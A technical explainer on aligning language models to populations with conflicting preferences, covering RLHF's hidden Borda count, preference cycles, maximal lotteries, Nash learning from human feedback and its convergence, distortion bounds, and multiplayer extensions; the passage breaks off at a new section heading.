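# Aligning AI to several groups with partly opposed preferences: from symmetric zero-sum games to general-sum games, bargaining and pluralistic methods

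## Learning from comparisons as a symmetric two-player game

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust an AI model to answer the way people want. A language model first learns to predict text, which by itself gives it little tendency to be helpful or honest. Developers can't hope to write a full specification of good answers, but people tend to recognize a good answer when they see one. So developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model on many thousands of these choices.

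People disagree, often for reasons that more data will not remove. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of controversial social questions, where some users want directness and others want the model to avoid harm and stereotypes. Such groups also agree on some points, since both presumably want the facts right. The usual methods nonetheless treat conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of one shared opinion, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes. A newer family of methods does not assume that all answers fit on a single scale, and sets up training as a game between two versions of a model.

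### One score per answer

A prompt x is what the user sends, and a response y is what the model sends back. A policy π is the model's rule for answering, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A preference model gives the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The formulas can omit x when the prompt is fixed.

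The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. It begins by fitting a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number. The link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal scores, half of people prefer each one. A gap of 1 means about 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90% do. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the collected choices most probable. Chess ratings work similarly.

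Next comes the training of the policy, which looks for the π that maximizes

(average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses) − τ · KL(π, μ).

Here μ is the reference model, which is the model before preference training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from μ. The penalty keeps π close to μ because the judgments mostly cover responses that a model like μ produces, so the scores of very different responses are unchecked. The weight τ sets the strength of the penalty. When τ is small, nearly all the probability ends up on the top-scoring response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

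### A cycle that no score can represent

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 put A above B, so A beats B with probability 2/3. Similarly, groups 1 and 2 make B beat C, and groups 2 and 3 make C beat A, each with probability 2/3. Every individual has a consistent ranking, but the population's preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a population with this same structure. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example in which people asked how best to spend a Sunday may collectively prefer going outdoors to reading, reading to television, and television to going outdoors.

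No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, A beats B more than half the time only if r(A) > r(B), so the cycle would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the scores match the 2 to 1 odds for A over B and for B over C, they imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, a predicted win rate of 80%, whereas the true rate is 33%.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited comparisons and a free choice of scores, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda count. In the cycle, if the data compare all responses equally often, all three averages are equal, so the responses get equal scores. Real training is noisy, however, and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that one response will probably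 get a slightly higher score by accident, and that the policy will then lean toward it.

A real but tiny imbalance has the same effect. If group 1 grows to 34% of the population and the others shrink to 33% each, A has the best average win rate by a third of a percentage point. A policy that maximizes the score without a penalty then answers A every time, even though 66% of people prefer C to A.

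### Maximal lotteries

One solution is to choose a probability distribution over responses instead of a single winner. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats in average pairwise comparison. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and credit Fishburn with developing it systematically. They note that computer scientists later rediscovered it as the "von Neumann winner".

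To find the lottery for the cycle, let M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) be the margin of y over y′. The margins are 1/3 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, and −1/3 in the other direction. Let the lottery pick A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its expected margin must be at least zero against each single response. It is then also at least zero against every mixture of them, because the margin against a mixture is a weighted average of the margins against the single responses.

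- Against A, the average margin is (c − b)/3, so c must be at least b.
- Against B, it is (a − c)/3, so a must be at least c.
- Against C, it is (b − a)/3, so b must be at least a.

Together these inequalities give a ≥ c ≥ b ≥ a, so a = b = c = 1/3 and the uniform lottery is the unique solution. In the 34–33–33 population, the same calculation gives 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C, so a small change in the population changes the lottery only slightly. Munos and colleagues use this smoothness as an argument for the approach. In their example, the reward-maximizing policy switches from one response to another when one type of person becomes slightly more or less common, while the lottery barely changes.

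When one response beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery always picks it, but RLHF may favor a different one. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue wins each of its contests by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery picks blue. Reward training favors red, which has the higher Borda score, 7 points to 6. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this against RLHF because blue is the majority's favorite. That criticism isn't obviously right, since nobody ranks red last and two of the five people rank blue last.

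### The game and its guarantee

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to whole policies. Extend the preference model from responses to policies by drawing a prompt, letting each policy answer it, and asking how often a random person prefers the first answer:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x, with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′.

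This is the win rate of π over π′. The NLHF objective is the policy whose worst win rate is as high as possible:

π⋆ = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

The formula describes a game. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), while the other picks π′ and receives P(π′ ≻ π). Everything that is special about this game follows from one fact about comparisons, namely that a person who does not prefer y to y′ prefers y′ to y (with ties counting as half each way). Hence:

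1. For any two responses, P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. Setting y′ = y shows that a response beats itself with probability 1/2.
2. Averaging over the responses of any two policies keeps the sum, so P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1. The payoffs add up to 1 whatever the players do. This makes the game constant-sum, and subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes it zero-sum.
3. Both players choose from the same set of policies, and swapping the policies swaps the payoffs. So the game is symmetric.
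4. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. By symmetry the second player can guarantee v too, which holds the first player to at most 1 − v. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the best guarantee equals the lowest such ceiling. So v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

Therefore, P(π⋆ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π′. When both players use π⋆, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes step 1 in matrix form as P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, where 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, and the win rate as π₁ᵀPπ₂. For one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty, π⋆ is the maximal lottery.

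If the policy can answer each prompt separately, π⋆ wins at least half the time against any rival on every prompt that ever comes up, not just on average over prompts. If it lost to some rival on one such prompt, another policy could copy that rival's answers there and π⋆'s answers everywhere else, and would then beat π⋆ more than half the time overall, which the guarantee rules out. But the guarantee is still an average over people, and the derivation does not show that any particular group is satisfied half the time.

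Munos and colleagues give two reasons besides cycles to prefer the game over the score. First, the two objectives can favor different policies even when Bradley–Terry describes people perfectly. Take three responses with scores 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69), and suppose the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Mixing those two gives the highest average score, about 0.73. Always giving the third response scores only 0.69, yet it wins 50 of every 99 comparisons against the mixture. In practice, a penalty for leaving the reference model can impose roughly this kind of constraint. Second, when Bradley–Terry does not fit, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were in the comparisons. An ideal preference model has no such dependence, because it takes both responses as input.

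### What the penalty does to the guarantee

In practice NLHF keeps the penalty for leaving the reference model and charges it to both players. The payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ).

The two players' payoffs still sum to 1, so the game is still symmetric and constant-sum, and Munos and colleagues prove that its equilibrium exists and is unique. Call that equilibrium ν. Its penalized payoff against any rival is at least 1/2. Moving the penalties to the other side gives its actual win rate:

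P(ν ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(ν, μ) − τ · KL(π′, μ).

Against a rival no further from the reference model than ν itself, ν is still guaranteed to win at least half the time. The guarantee is stronger against the reference model, since the last term is zero. A rival further away than ν may win more than half the time.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the reference model gives each response half the time, and the penalty weight τ is 0.1. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy always answers A. With it, the policy answers A about 73% of the time, and a rival that always answers A beats it in 52.7% of comparisons. This modest loss is arguably worth accepting to keep the policy where the preference data are reliable. However, the claim that the trained policy "wins at least half the time against anything" is false for the penalized game, which is often the actual training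 target.

The usual yardstick for how far a policy is from equilibrium is the duality gap:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

The gap is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against π minus the lowest win rate π can be held to. These two rates sum to 1 in the symmetric game, so the gap is twice the amount by which the best response's win rate exceeds 50%, as *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the three-group cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three and has a gap of 1/3. Splitting evenly between A and B reduces the gap to 1/6, and the uniform lottery reduces it to zero. In the 60% example, the penalized equilibrium ν has a gap of zero in the penalized game but about 0.05 in the original game, so a paper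 that reports only the penalized gap leaves out this bias.

### Self-play, and which policy converges

Linear programming finds the equilibrium quickly when there are only a few possible responses, but a language model can produce far too many strings for that, so training has to approach the equilibrium by self-play. The model and an opponent made from it answer the same prompt, a preference model compares the two answers, and an update makes the winning kind of answer more likely. One network can play both sides because the game is symmetric.

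Training against a fixed opponent is simpler than self-play. Munos and colleagues tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, with a large language model as judge. The model trained only to beat the starting model won 94% of comparisons against it, but just 21% against a model trained by plain self-play. The best results came from training against opponents that blended the current policy with the starting one. One model trained this way beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, though Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't clean because the two approaches rely on different learned models of preference.

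Self-play may never settle when preferences form a cycle. If the policy always answers A, the best reply is always C, the best reply to that is always B, and the best reply to that is always A again. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same game to image generators, avoids these jumps between responses by adding a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. A standard small-step rule of this type, the multiplicative weights update, multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · P(y ≻ π)), where π is the current policy and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. Even with small steps, the policy can spiral away from the equilibrium in games with a cycle.

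The average of all the policies along the way does converge. In the A, C, B, A sequence, the average is the uniform lottery, even though no policy in the sequence is close to it. Theorists call this average-iterate convergence. It is good enough for small matrix games but close to useless for language models, because deploying the average would mean storing every checkpoint, each a full model, and picking one at random for each answer. Developers ship the final checkpoint, so they need last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

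The penalty damps the circling by pulling the policy inward. With Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the last policy provably converges to ν, and the KL divergence between them is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. A smaller τ moves ν closer to the true equilibrium but loosens this bound in proportion to 1/τ².

COMAL, short for Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm, gets around the tension by moving the reference model. It repeats two steps:

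1. Solve the penalized game, with the current policy as the reference.
2. Make the solution the new reference.

If the process stops moving, the policy is the solution of a penalized game centered on itself. At that point the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so the policy is also an equilibrium of the original game, and the full 50% guarantee holds again. Liu and colleagues prove that no round moves the policy further from the equilibrium, and that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium. The proof needs an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the initial model can produce. Real language models violate this assumption because they give a little probability to gibberish, and a response that loses to all others has probability zero in every equilibrium. The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect convergence in real systems but doesn't guarantee it.

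The first version of *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods on three responses whose preferences form an uneven cycle. Response b beats a and c beats b with probability 0.9, while a beats c with probability 0.8, so the equilibrium gives a, b and c weights of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Repeated DPO swung between policies that gave almost all their weight to one response. The method from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which aims at the same equilibrium, also cycled, as did an iterated version of IPO, a relative of DPO without the Bradley–Terry assumption. A method with a fixed reference model converged, but not to the equilibrium, which only COMAL reached.

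The evidence from real models is more mixed. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. COMAL's win rate against every competing training method was above 60% with Llama and above 56% with Qwen, but the judge was the same equal blend of two reward models that had supplied the training signal. With GPT-4 as judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, repeated IPO came out slightly ahead of COMAL for both models. Beating half a dozen rivals also does not establish a small duality gap, because the gap is measured against the strongest possible rival.

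Chen and colleagues show that an "optimistic" form of the multiplicative weights update, like COMAL, reaches the unpenalized equilibrium in the last iterate, but without a moving reference. After an initial phase, its error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their proof also assumes an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found that their convergence proof for plain self-play holds only when the penalty is strong enough, and that weaker penalties may leave training unstable. They therefore keep the fixed reference and add a second anchor, a slowly updated copy of the policy.

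### What the game takes for granted

The 50% guarantee assumes that there are two players, that they share one preference model, and that their payoffs are exactly opposed. Cai and colleagues describe a more general setting with any number of players, each with its own set of policies and its own payoff, which may depend on what all the players do.

The two players in NLHF are rival policies, usually copies of one model, rather than groups of people. Adding a fourth group to the three-group cycle would change the values in the payoff matrix but not the number of players.

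The groups affect the game only through the shared preference model, which pools their preferences in proportion to group size before the game begins. A win rate of 2/3 for A might mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that two of three equally sized groups love it and the third hates it. Both cases produce the same game and the same equilibrium.

Assuming that payoffs are exactly opposed is harmless when the players are competing versions of one model, since one version's win is the other's loss. The assumption fails for groups of people, because two groups that disagree about tone can both gain from a more accurate answer. Payoffs that always sum to 1 can't represent that shared gain.

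## What is lost when groups are pooled into one game

Consider a population of two groups and a prompt with three possible responses. Response A suits the majority, C suits the minority, and B is a compromise. Each group puts a value on each response, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal):

| Response | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
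| C | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Suppose for now that people always pick the response they value more. The majority ranks A over B over C, and the minority has the reverse order, so A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each with probability 0.6. Since A wins both of its comparisons, the maximal lottery and NLHF without a penalty both put all their weight on A, which gives the majority a value of 1 and the minority a value of 0.

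That outcome has some merit, because A has the highest average utility. But if the value of B rises to 0.7 for both groups, B becomes the best response on average. The majority still prefers A to B and the minority still prefers C to B, so all three win rates stay at 60% and the NLHF policy still answers A every time. It would do so even if B were worth 0.99 to both groups, where the majority would give up almost nothing by accepting B and the minority would gain almost everything.

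Reward training does no better here. If the data compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%, so the reward model also ranks A first.

Pooling discards both the strength of people's preferences and the record of who holds which preference. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, isolate the second loss with an example. Half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pooled comparison comes out at 50%, so the pooled data don't show that B is the compromise. Chance variation in the data may then lead the policy to favor A or C, which leaves half the people with nothing. A developer who had kept the group labels could see that B gives both groups 1/2.

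### The voting rule inside reward learning

The link between Bradley–Terry reward learning and the Borda count is an exact theorem with a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws the responses to compare. Then

Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ z) over z drawn from D.

With unlimited comparisons and a free score for each response, let r⋆ be the scores that fit best. For any two responses that D can produce, r⋆(y) > r⋆(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′). Halpern and colleagues prove it as follows:

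1. At the best fit, a small change in r⋆(y) can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives Borda(y) = average of σ(r⋆(y) − r⋆(z)) over z. In words, the average win rate that the scores predict for y equals its actual average win rate.
2. The right-hand side is f(r⋆(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r⋆(z)) over z. This function f is the same for every response, and it increases with t.
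3. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and the other way around.

DPO follows the same rule, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Developers have therefore chosen a voting rule without meaning to, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

The Borda count favors broadly acceptable options and gives little weight to intense support. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains that the Borda count in effect passes each person's utility through a curve before averaging. When utilities are roughly bell-shaped, the curve is S-shaped, so it flattens very high and very low values. In one of the paper's examples, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form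 of US student aid, and preference learning gives their interest too little weight.

Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines discard even more by replacing the split on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% one, and the fitted model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule.

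Near-duplicate responses can also change the outcome. In the earlier example with red, green and blue, all five people put green directly below red, so green is effectively a slightly worse copy of red. Reward training favors red when green is in the data, but without green, blue wins by three votes to two. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries in this way, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies still can.

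### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers y to y′, the Borda count always ranks y higher. Anyone who prefers y′ to some third response also prefers y to it, so y beats every other response at least as often as y′ does. But the theorem assumed that each response's score could be set independently, while real reward models compute scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that under this restriction, reward learning can reverse a preference that everyone shares.

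A small example makes the mechanism visible. Suppose responses differ only in detail and humor, and the reward must be a weighted sum of the two. For 60% of people, a unit of detail is worth 1 and a unit of humor −0.1. For the other 40%, detail is worth −0.1 and humor 1. People compare four responses:

| Response | Detail | Humor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | 1 | 0 |
| Funny | 0 | 1 |
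| Improved plain | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Everyone prefers the improved response to the plain one, with a gain of 0.008 for the majority and 0.019 for the minority. But a Bradley–Terry fit to all six comparisons gives detail and humor weights of about 0.32 and −0.29, respectively, which ranks the improved response below the plain one.

The error arises because the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is. When the funny and plain responses are compared, the majority's faint dislike of humor outvotes the minority's strong liking, so humor gets a negative weight. The one comparison on which everyone agrees hardly affects the fit, because the two responses differ so little in their features. Reversing that pair does little harm. The negative weight on humor is more serious, because the model will now penalize jokes everywhere, even though a unit of humor is worth +0.34 averaged over the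 population.

The theorem applies beyond Bradley–Terry to any method that fits a linear reward by minimizing a strictly convex loss, or a convex loss that never decreases, as long as the loss can fall below its value at a tie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the proof, which also uses a pair of nearly identical responses. Even when the majority's choices form a consistent ranking that some reward in the class can express, the method may return a different ranking, which violates a second standard requirement.

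More flexible reward models do not remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer classes in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). These results are existence proofs, so they do not show how often a deployed reward model makes such errors, and complete unanimity is rare. The failures are at least partly avoidable for linear rewards, because *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates both requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

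### How much average utility pooling can cost

People are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency is useful because it depends on how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Person i has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))), where β measures how decisive people are. At β ≈ 4.6, a person picks an ideal response over a worthless one 99% of the time, but someone who barely cares chooses almost at random. Weak preferences therefore partly cancel out in the pooled data, unlike strong ones.

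In the three-response example with β ≈ 4.6, A beats B in 56% of comparisons when B is worth 0.55. When B is worth 0.7, A wins only 49.5%, and since B also beats C, NLHF now picks B. NLHF switches to B at about 0.69, although B has the better average from 0.6 upward. So the pooled comparisons carry some information about how strong the preferences are, but they distort it.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio that they call distortion:

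distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility the method delivers).

The worst case runs over all populations, and a distortion of 1 would be perfect. For NLHF, the bound rests on one inequality. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, L for 1/4 (the steepest slope of σ), and ℓ for (σ(β) − 1/2)/β (the slope of the straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at β). Then

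P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)).

To see why, take one person who values x at u and y at v.

- If u ≥ v, the curve rises no faster than its steepest slope, so this person's win probability exceeds 1/2 by at most βL(u − v). That is at most β(Lu − ℓv), because ℓ is no larger than L.
- If u < v, the curve lies below the straight line of slope ℓ, so the excess over 1/2 is at most βℓ(u − v). That is again at most β(Lu − ℓv).

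Averaging over people gives the inequality, since the right-hand side is linear in the utilities.

The 50% guarantee does the rest. Putting the NLHF policy in for x and the policy with the best average utility for y makes the left-hand side at least zero, so L · U(NLHF) ≥ ℓ · U(best). Hence

U(best) / U(NLHF) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about β/2 when β is large. At β ≈ 4.6 the bound is 2.34, so NLHF delivers at least 43% of the best average utility. The same bound holds when the policy must stay close to a reference model, provided the comparison is with policies that are no further away.

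RLHF has worse bounds than NLHF, and DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because the two methods are equivalent in this model. Without a reference model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of NLHF's, or about 5.5 at β ≈ 4.6, and for large β it is at least about β. With a reference model, it can grow exponentially in β.

The exponential case needs an unusual data set, in which nearly all comparisons involve a response *c* that the reference model almost never produces. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to use *c*, so it can only choose between *a* and *b*. Nearly everyone mildly prefers *a* to *b*, while a tiny minority strongly prefers *b*. Both usually lose to *c*, but the minority's comparisons give *b* slightly more wins against *c* than *a* gets. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*, and the policy moves to *b*, although *a* has a far higher average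 utility. NLHF avoids this error because its opponent must also stay close to the reference model, so the game compares only available policies.

It is unclear how much this counts against RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference model produces. When the two distributions match, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to β, as NLHF does, though the constant may be larger. Developers can often make the distributions match by sampling the responses to compare from the reference model, and the two methods then differ only modestly in worst-case average utility.

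### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Average utility can be high while one group gets nothing, as with group A at the start. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient". In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities (one of several welfare rules for sharing a single policy) ranks the first response higher. To apply such a rule, a developer has to know how utilities are spread across people.

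*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a developer can learn about that spread by asking each person very few questions. In its model, each response has an embedding φ, a list of numbers that represents the text. Each person has a unit vector θ and values the response at θ · φ. When comparing two responses, the person picks the first if θ · q is positive, where q is the first response's embedding minus the second's. The developer can ask about any direction q.

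One question per person is enough to find the average utility of every response. For a single person, the average of all the directions q that would get a yes points along θ, by symmetry, and has a known constant length. Averaging the directions that get a yes over many people, each of whom answers one random question, therefore gives the population's average θ, which determines the average utility of any response.

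This result relies on assumptions that the three-response example did not make, which is why perfectly consistent answers there could not distinguish a B worth 0.55 from a B worth 0.7. Here every θ has the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anyone else, and the developer has an endless supply of different responses to ask about. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also aims to recover average utility, or something close to it, from single comparisons by restricting the form that utilities can take. Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can learn the average from anonymous comparisons without extra assumptions of this kind.

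Even under these generous assumptions, a developer cannot infer the spread of utilities from pooled comparisons. If half the population has the vector θ and the other half has −θ, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever θ is, and every response has an average utility of zero. A response whose embedding is at right angles to θ gives everyone zero utility, while one that points along θ gives half the people positive utility and the other half negative utility. An inequality-averse developer would prefer the first kind but could not identify it, however many people answer.

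Asking each person a second question changes this. In the population of Zhong and colleagues, half the people rank A over B over C, and the other half rank them in reverse. If each person chooses between A and B, then between B and C, and answers consistently, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, and everyone who picks B over A also picks C over B. In a population of indifferent people who flip coins, only half of those who pick A would then pick B. Each question splits 50–50 in both populations, so they can be told apart only by linking each person's two answers.

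Under the linear model, Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of θ. Single answers determine the average of any polynomial in θ that changes sign when θ does, such as a utility, but not the average of quantities that keep their sign, such as a squared utility. Pairs of answers from one person determine those averages too, because a squared utility is the product of two sign-changing quantities and the pairs measure such products. Alternatively, the developer can ask each person a single graded question about whether they prefer one response to the other by more than a fixed margin. For almost any margin, that also identifies the whole distribution.

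These theorems depend on linear utilities, vectors of equal length and the ability to write a pair of responses for any direction. A real developer could meet the last condition only roughly. The positive results also concern what a developer could learn in principle, and estimating each group's preferences from limited data is a separate problem. Preference data sets typically omit annotator identifiers, as Ge and colleagues note, so 200 comparisons made by one person can't be distinguished from comparisons made by 200 different people. Keeping an anonymous code for each annotator would preserve the links between answers with almost no extra work.

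### The case for pooling

In NLHF's defense, no other method working under the same restrictions can guarantee more. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population on which every such rule fails. Their example has β ≈ 4.6 and a large number of responses, one of which is special. A small group, 2.3% of people, values the special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few people with a strong preference balance the many who are nearly indifferent, so every comparison comes out at 50%.

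The special response has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the roughly 0.0098 of each other response. Since all the win rates are equal, no rule can do better than guess which response is special, and with many responses the guess is almost always wrong. So any rule that sees one anonymous comparison per person and must choose a single policy for everyone has a distortion of at least 2.34 in the worst case. NLHF guarantees exactly this factor, so for this goal, a developer who can't collect richer feedback has no reason to look for a better way to pool the comparisons.

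This defense, however, covers only the population's average utility, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that NLHF's guarantee does not extend to subgroups. The defense also depends on noise in people's answers, because the bound grows without limit as β grows and the noise shrinks. Suppose people never make mistakes, 60% of them value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. NLHF then picks A because the majority prefers it, although A's average utility is about one sixty-seventh of B's.

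The lower bound for all rules assumes one comparison per person. When people answer two or more questions, Gölz and colleagues can extend it only to rules that give little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head contest. These include NLHF and the Borda count, but a rule that used the links between a person's answers might avoid the bound. Group labels are another way to avoid it. In the three-response example, labeled comparisons would show that every member of the minority ranks A last, which the pooled figure of 60% does not show.

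## Adding players while keeping one shared preference model

NLHF pits one policy against one opponent. An obvious extension is to add more opponents, in the hope that a policy that does well against several will suit a wider range of people. Whether it does depends on how the game scores a response compared with several others at once.

### Averaging over opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, let n policies compete under one shared preference model. In their method, MNPO, each policy tries to raise its average win rate against the others while staying close to the reference model μ:

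payoff of πᵢ = average of P(πᵢ ≻ πⱼ) over opponents j − τ · KL(πᵢ, μ).

With two players this is the NLHF payoff, apart from the opponent's penalty, which player i can't influence. The formal definition in the paper allows a preference model that compares one response with a whole group, but the training rule uses only pairwise win rates. At each step, player i's new probability for a response y is proportional to

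(geometric mean of πⱼ(y) over opponents j) · exp(η · average of P(y ≻ πⱼ) over opponents j).

The player starts from a blend of its opponents' policies and shifts probability toward responses that beat those opponents on average. This is the multiplicative weights update with several opponents instead of one. As in the two-player game, the convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies across iterations.

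Training n language models side by side would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues use past versions of a single model as the opponents. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The preference model picks a winner and a loser.
3. Training pushes the policy's log odds of the winner over the loser toward a weighted sum of the past versions' log odds, plus a target gap.

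This procedure uses the past versions only to set the baseline from which the new policy should move, and never samples responses from them. They therefore act more like a blended reference model than like several opponents. If the only "opponent" is the original reference model, the method becomes DPO with a suitable choice of loss.

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, for three rounds with fresh prompts each time. GPT-5-mini judged the results on three benchmarks of open-ended questions. Scores on the first two are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) is an earlier method based on the two-player game.

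| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

MNPO leads throughout. Its lead over INPO persists in repeated runs, but the size depends on the judge. The lead is about 1 point with GPT-5-mini, 1.4 points with GPT-4.1 and almost 5 points with an older GPT-4 model. On mathematics and coding tests, MNPO averages 48.1 and INPO 47.1. Part of that lead comes from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, where MNPO solved one of the 30 problems (3.33%) and INPO solved none.

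Two-player training alone can produce larger gains than these. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds. GPT-4o was both the annotator and the judge, which probably inflated the result.

It is also unclear how much of MNPO's lead comes from the number of players. In a test that varied only this number, the AlpacaEval score was 54.34 with two players, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four. But INPO uses both the current policy and the reference model as baselines, so it is a three-player method under Wu and colleagues' classification. It already achieves more than half of the gain from two players to three. The remaining gap of about one point may partly reflect tuning, since Wu and colleagues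 searched over a grid of weights for the past versions but ran INPO with its published settings.

One reward model, which scores each response separately, supplied all the preferences for these MNPO results, so the experiment did not involve groups that disagree. Picking winners by a single score also can't produce a preference cycle. The benchmarks therefore do not test how MNPO handles the conflicting preferences that motivated it.

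### Why the equilibrium stays the same

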